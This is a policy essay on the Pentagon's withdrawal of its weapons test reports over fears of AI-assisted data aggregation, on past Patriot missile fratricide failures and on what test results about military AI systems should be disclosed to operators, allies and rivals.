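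Officials who clear documents for release review them one at a time and cannot foresee everything that others might combine them with. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. With 10,000 public facts about American weapons, there are about 50 million pairs. No staff could check them all, but an AI system might pick out the promising ones. If 1,000 of those facts, or 10%, appear only in the test reports, removing the reports would cut the number of pairs by 19%, to about 40.5 million, and the number of three-fact combinations by 27%.

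Old reports can also stay useful, because a warship or aircraft serves for decades and replacing a bad component may take years. The office writes about many of the same programmes every year, so a reader with the whole series can see which defects persist.

Some disclosures could do harm even if nobody exploits them. The last report before the removal, in March 2026, said that tests of the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile had not produced enough data to judge whether it was effective in combat (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile*, 2026). A weapon meant to deter China or Russia deters them less if they doubt that it works.

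Swire concludes that secrecy tends to help in military settings. This also supports the Department's position, since engineers with the right access card can still read every report and work on the defects.

### What evidence there is

Harmless records can become revealing when combined. Researchers have re-identified people in anonymised data this way, without modern AI. There is also evidence that language models make good use of published descriptions of weaknesses. GPT-4 exploited most of the known software flaws it was tested on when given such descriptions, but few without them.

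Military officials report a similar worry about movement data. In *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated surveillance networks* (2026), unnamed officials at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and weapons, discuss the cameras that read number plates across the United States. One said that advanced AI helps hostile people exploit some kinds of data on a larger scale than before. The same official was less worried about someone seeing a number plate than about them connecting it to the purpose and timing of a journey. FAS similarly says that AI used in government surveillance can infer people's contacts and intentions from separate sets of data, even if each set was obtained legally.

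Number plates suit this kind of analysis because a camera network records vast numbers of sightings, each with an exact place, time and identifier. The test reports are short by comparison and contain yearly judgements in prose, many of them general. The 2025 report runs to about 350 pages, so 25 reports of that length would total about 8,750. At 50 pages an hour, one analyst could read them all in 175 hours, or a little over four working weeks. China and Russia could have done this long before language models existed. If AI has made the reports more dangerous, it has done so by making them easier to combine with much larger collections, and the Department would have to show that the reports add something important to the result.

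It has not shown this publicly. The passages the press quoted from its statement give no example of anyone having built such a profile. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth what analysis had led to the removal and requested an answer by 26 August.

The Department could test its own argument by giving an AI system every public source on a few weapons except the test reports, asking it to list the weapons' weaknesses, and then asking again with the reports included. Experts with access to the classified facts could grade both lists. Only the improvement from the first list to the second would count against the reports, as Oksuz and colleagues would count only the extra success that an explanation gives an attacker. The graded lists would have to stay secret, but the Department could show them to the armed services committees.

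Without such a test, the argument could justify withholding almost anything, because even the price of a missile or the name of the factory that makes it might matter in combination with another fact. Grazier's criteria for the F-35 at least let a reviewer decide which paragraphs to remove. The Department could reasonably reply that the danger lies in combinations of facts, which no reviewer can judge paragraph by paragraph. But that reasoning would justify withholding the good news in the reports as well as the bad.

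Rivals may also have better sources than the public reports. In 2011 the Department admitted to losing 24,000 files in a single intrusion into a defence company's network (Euronews, 2018). A country that can steal design documents learns little from a public summary. The reports may be more useful to a smaller state or an armed group that can't steal such documents but has weapons that could exploit the weaknesses described. Such a reader falls within Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of ability.

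### Copies

The office deleted the links to the reports but left many of the files online, so people could still open them with the right address or find them through a search engine. The files were still there when POGO checked on 17 August, more than two weeks later. POGO then published its own archive of the annual reports, along with the lists it had found of the programmes the office oversees.

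The announcement also drew attention to the collection. Telyashev (2026) reported the removal on the Russian news site Vesti on 5 August and mentioned the Department's fear that adversaries would use AI to mine the reports.

Suppose a rival had a 90% chance of using the old reports while the Department hosted them, and has an 85% chance now that it must look for POGO's copies. Removing the reports would then have cut the expected harm by less than 6%. The real reduction may be smaller, because an AI system that searches the web can find POGO's archive about as easily as it could find the original.

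Future reports are different because an enemy could get a report that was never public only by stealing it or persuading someone with access to hand it over. The argument from assembly is much stronger for these reports than for the 25 years of reports the office tried to withdraw. The office could also publish late, once the services had repaired the worst defects, or describe a kind of failure without the conditions that cause it. Either would keep more information public than putting the reports on a locked website.

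### A smaller test office

Fourteen months before the removal, Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 74% to the office's staff and nearly 80% to its budget, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). According to the memo, the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, and an official defended them as "rooting out redundancies". Officials who disagreed told CNN that no other body independently audits weapons for all the services.

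The GAO examined the result in June 2026, and Warren and Norcross quote its findings at length. Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, and programmes on the oversight list from 265 to 173 (POGO counts a fall from 251 to 152). Some of the remaining staff had to oversee weapons they knew little about. For roughly two months they could not access the central store of test data, because the memo had ended the contract for managing it. The GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

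Congress responded in December 2025 with provisions that require the Department to request enough money for the office's duties and restrict cutting seven of its testing programmes until September 2027. Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* prints the provisions. The Department nevertheless proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft.

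Fear of AI cannot explain the staff cuts, because having fewer testers does not make a weapon's flaws harder for an enemy to find. The cuts also weaken the security case for the removal. If the public can no longer press for repairs, the Department depends on its own staff to find defects and insist that they be fixed. If it had hidden its test results for security alone, it would have reason to test more, but it has dismissed most of the people who did that work.

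This does not prove that the security reason is a pretext. Different officials may have had different motives, and Henninger may sincerely fear what AI can do with the archive. Grazier, now at the Stimson Center, a think tank, went too far in calling the secrecy "proof positive" that American weapons are garbage, since a government might also hide reports on weapons that work well. Another critic, the former congressional budget analyst Winslow Wheeler, said that pressure from the services and industry had already made the reports much less critical. If he is right, both the public and foreign analysts lost less in July than they would have in the 2000s.

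The claim that publicity gets weapons fixed rests mainly on history and the judgement of watchdog groups. In 1986, for example, Congress created an office to oversee live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to assess whether its crew would survive, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle. Such cases show that independent testers can expose what a service prefers to hide, but not how many defects the services fixed because the public, and not just Congress, could read about them.

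### What the reports say about AI

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) discusses AI mainly as something the military does not yet know how to test well. In the introduction, Carroll Quade, then performing the director's duties, writes that test ranges, rules and staff must keep pace with AI, autonomy and other technologies. He calls for large, sustained investment in test facilities, including ones that can imitate enemy systems with AI. Because the Department plans to use AI extensively, he also wants better measurement of the workload, fatigue and frustration of the people who operate its systems.

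In the introduction, Quade discloses a general gap in AI testing, not the failure of a particular system. A reader would look for particular failures in the chapters on individual programmes, which include unmanned aircraft, command networks and missile defence. An enemy can do little with the general disclosure, since testing AI is hard for every army. But a lawmaker voting on money for an autonomous weapon can ask who tested it, on what range and against what simulated enemy, and can withhold the money until there is an answer.

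The next report is due by 31 January 2027. Congress has ordered the office to assess in it the network that will link the country's missile defences and the Joint Fires Network. When Responsible Statecraft asked whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site, the official did not say. Congress must still receive a version without restrictions on sharing, so any member could publish it.

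## What operators, allies and rivals are told about military systems

Lawmakers use test results to decide whether to buy a weapon, but its crew needs those results to know when to trust it. In 2003 the US Army took Patriot air defence batteries to war with a weakness that tests had already exposed. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

Patriot tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator agrees, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. People had programmed the rules it used to classify targets, so it was an automated system rather than a learned model.

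### Two friendly aircraft

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in what they thought was self-defence and killed both men on board.

The British inquiry found several causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded signal, had failed without the airmen knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited,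 the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that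 did not exist and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The precaution had created a new failure mode, which the officer either did not know about or forgot under pressure.

### What the tests had shown

Patriot had repeatedly targeted friendly aircraft in tests. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing one's own side) in the early 1990s. In one later exercise, Patriot would have shot down four F-16 fighters if its missiles had been real. A military spokesperson confirmed to Boese (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that the system had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and friendly forces again in April 2002. Transponder checks had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had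 pushed through a lasting fix.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the test findings about misclassified targets did not get into operator training, tactics or standing procedures. He leaves open whether nobody told the users or they were told and did little about it. Pilots knew more from experience. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, they feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

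Even an accurate statistic could have misled the crews. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 missions, which a manufacturer could fairly call rare. But enemy missiles were much rarer than friendly aircraft. US batteries fired on only nine missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, which depends on the number of friendly aircraft nearby as well as the computer's accuracy.

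Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, told CBS that the Army had objected that publishing the system's problems would help the enemy. That argument might justify keeping test results from the public, but it cannot justify leaving them out of operators' training. Swire, in arguing for military secrecy, assumes that commanders can warn their own side privately, as the Army could have done with Patriot.

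Hawley attributes the failure mainly to overconfidence. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it remained unpublished, and he did not persuade the developers he spoke to. Test staff also tended to dismiss problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and most were not fixed.

### A warning without a number

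A warning can reach the crew and still be too vague to use. In February 1991 Israel gave the US Army data showing that Patriot's tracking became less accurate the longer its computer ran. The system calculates where a missile should appear next and points the radar there, but a small timing error shifted that search area by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and Patriot would lose the missile.

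The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that on 21 February 1991 the office in charge of Patriot warned users that "very long run times" could affect targeting and said a software change was coming. The office did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a problem. Four days later, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not engage the missile. The new software reached Dhahran the next day.

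Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The operators needed to know what condition caused the failure, but not why. An instruction to restart every few hours would have told them what to do without explaining the fault, and an enemy who intercepted it would have had little to exploit once the crews obeyed.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that after the 2003 war in Iraq, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator's consent before Patriot fires. Instructors also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested new software a few years after the war, Patriot crews again fired on friendly aircraft in simulated engagements. The request to release that software mostly left out the problems with operators and training, so officials deciding whether to field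 it could have missed what the testers had learned.

### Recording the limits of a learned model

The British inquiry was able to examine Patriot's criteria and concluded that they were too broad. Nobody can read the criteria of a large learned model in the same way, so its users rely more on records of how it behaved in tests.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why those records are hard to produce. Testers cannot cover every possibility or safely assume that a result in one setting will hold in another, because learned models are sensitive to small changes in input and developers often change the system during testing. A record therefore needs to identify the version tested and the test conditions.

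The Department wants testers to join a project early and keep evaluating the system as it changes, including after the military starts using it. They should examine the training data, the model and the complete system, and describe its performance and risks to the officials who decide whether to buy or field it. They should also inform the people who write the *concept of employment*, a plan for how troops will use the system. This matters more than sending another report to headquarters, because Patriot's test findings did not reach the people who wrote its training and procedures. The guidebook also lists "calibrated trust" as a subject to test, meaning operators should trust a system as much as its performance deserves.

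*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring certification of a system before the military awards a contract for it. The certification evidence would show the military and Congress when the system was most likely to fail. Having this evidence before the contract is awarded would help because the military can still demand a different design.

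A certificate can become misleading when a system is moved to a new setting. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance systems used in Ukraine and later sent to a desert. She supports testing and certifying them again for the new setting. She also cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, who argues that a commander must know when a system will work and when it won't, but doesn't have to be able to explain it. After an unlawful attack, investigators may still need an explanation to determine whether a person or the machine was responsible. A live confidence score may also help, but a crew with less than a minute to decide has little time to interpret it.

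### A safety manual that is also a guide to camouflage

Suppose a drone uses a learned model to find tanks, and tests show that it often misses tanks under a certain kind of netting. Operators who have the test record can send another sensor to check any netting they see, but an enemy who has it can buy more of that netting.

An invented example shows what each side gains from knowing about the weakness. The model finds 90% of tanks in the open and 30% of those under netting, but operators who know about the weakness can find 70% of the tanks under netting. An enemy who knows about it keeps 80% of its tanks under netting instead of 10%. The table shows the share of all tanks that the operators find in each case.

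| | Enemy does not know | Enemy knows |
|---|---|---|
| Operators do not know | 84% | 42% |
| Operators know | 88% | 74% |

Warning the operators raises the share of tanks they find by only 4 percentage points if the enemy doesn't know about the weakness, but by 32 points if it does. If any warning is certain to leak to the enemy, warned operators find 74% of the tanks. Unwarned operators find 84% if the enemy doesn't discover the weakness on its own, and 42% if it does. Warning them is therefore still better if the chance of the enemy discovering it unaided is above about 24%, which is (84 − 74) ÷ (84 − 42). An enemy can find such weaknesses by capturing a drone or by noticing which of its tanks survive.

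The model can also make the opposite mistake, a false alarm, such as classifying a bus as a tank. Patriot's worst failures in 2003 were false alarms. Operators, allies and civilians urgently need to know when these happen, and the information is less useful to an enemy trying to hide. It could still help an enemy build cheap decoys or trick the operators into attacking the wrong target. A military could therefore share its record of false alarms more widely than its record of missed targets, after checking which entries would help an enemy design a decoy.

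A military may not be able to keep a weakness secret once its operators act on it. If drones that miss targets in snow stay on the ground whenever it snows, an enemy will eventually guess why. The military can hide the pattern by flying some missions in the snow anyway, with a person checking the pictures.

### What allies need to know

The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. Those procedures did not allow for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries, and the Ministry of Defence said that allowing for them might have led to a different route. The instructions for flying without a working transponder were also misleading.

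An ally that knows about a failure mode can sometimes protect itself without changing the weapon. After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder by radio signal after take-off and modifying the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every kind of transponder failure. For these precautions, the British needed to know only that Patriot might classify an aircraft without a working transponder as a missile, and did not need its computer code.

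British and American investigators shared evidence openly after the Tornado was lost. The public waited much longer for an account of White's death. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings because its commander had asked for a review. Such a delay is less harmful if allied pilots receive a private warning in the meantime.

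International commitments on military AI call for less than this. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and 54 countries had endorsed it by the time Marijan wrote. Under the declaration, a country's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit its systems. Marijan calls this *internal transparency*, and she uses *external transparency* to mean giving information to other governments or the public. Canada and Portugal lead a group that is developing common practices under the declaration, but Marijan thinks it is unclear how much even allies will tell one another.

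Allies have practical reasons to be cautious about sharing a full list of a system's failures with each other. A shared list is easier to steal, and an ally may one day sell weapons to an enemy. A warning that covers only what an ally's pilots must do is safer to share.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

Rivals also need some information. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* misread what was happening and shot down an Iranian airliner. Neither side gains from an accidental attack that starts a war, and both could save money by agreeing to limit a dangerous weapon.

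In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are uncommon because the inspections they require can also help a rival attack. A country will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival is doing the same. But if inspectors have to see nearly everything to detect cheating, a country may find a costly arms race safer than letting them in. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the inspections of Iraq after 1991, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq's government, for example, had reason to fear that inspections thorough enough to prove it had disarmed would also make the country easier to attack.

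Their argument implies that agreements are easiest where inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. Counting large missiles can meet that condition, since their number reveals little about how to defeat them. Software is harder to check, because an inspector can count drones but their owner could install a different model as soon as the inspector leaves. To find out what a model does, the inspector would have to run it on many examples, which is also how an enemy would look for its weaknesses. The researchers who beat KataGo needed little more than the ability to run the program.

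Cryptography may eventually ease this problem. A government could in principle use an audit like the one Rabanser and colleagues designed for lenders to prove to a rival that its target-recognition model rarely mistakes buses for tanks on an agreed set of pictures, without revealing the model. The rival would still have to trust that the pictures were realistic and that the government's drones carried the same model.

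### What a rival can safely learn

*Confidence-building measures* are more modest than arms control. Governments exchange information or agree on practices that reduce misunderstandings, without necessarily giving up weapons. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed that countries exchange their standards and procedures for deploying autonomous weapons, and describe the human control over each system. Marijan also cites a 2021 proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre to share information about how militaries test AI.

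She argues that openness can build trust between governments and help civil society groups check whether governments keep their agreements. Scientists from other safety-critical fields could also spot problems that a military had missed. But she expects much of the technology to remain secret, and warns that detailed information could help an attacker corrupt a system's data or interfere with its operation. She therefore wants both binding rules on unacceptable uses and voluntary exchanges, and hopes for "translucency" about the systems that most affect international security.

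The kinds of information differ in how much they would help a rival.

| Information | How it could reassure a rival | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve an attack | A machine cannot start one alone | Disrupt communication with that person |
| Testing procedures | The military looks for dangerous errors and tests again after updates | Look for conditions that the tests leave out |
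| Behaviour that may trigger the weapon | Pilots can avoid setting it off by accident | Approach without triggering it, or trigger it deliberately |
| Test results for each condition | The weapon works as its owner claims | Choose camouflage and decoys |

Testing procedures seem to be the best thing to disclose first. The Department of Defense has already published its guidebook for testing AI systems, with no limits on distribution. Chinese and Russian officers can read how the department wants its testers to examine a system, but they cannot learn from the guidebook which systems fail in snow. The military can reduce the remaining risk by publishing the rules for choosing test conditions while keeping the full list of conditions secret.

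Disclosing procedures gives limited reassurance because a government may not follow them, or may follow them and then ignore the results. The Pentagon could truthfully have said that it tested Patriot with real aircraft and soldiers before 2003, without revealing that the system kept targeting friendly planes. A rival worried about accidents would learn more from a promise to report serious ones, with enough detail to show what changed afterwards. If the rival has already seen the incident, such as the loss of its own aircraft, reporting it would give away less than listing weaknesses that no outsider has noticed.

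Assurances without evidence may persuade nobody. Marijan describes how Israel responded to reports about AI systems that suggest targets in Gaza. Israel said it did not use AI to select targets without human involvement, but it gave little information about how the systems worked, and critics were not satisfied. It could have described how long people spend checking each suggestion and how often they reject one. Those figures would give more information about human control than the assurance did, without revealing how an enemy could hide from the system.
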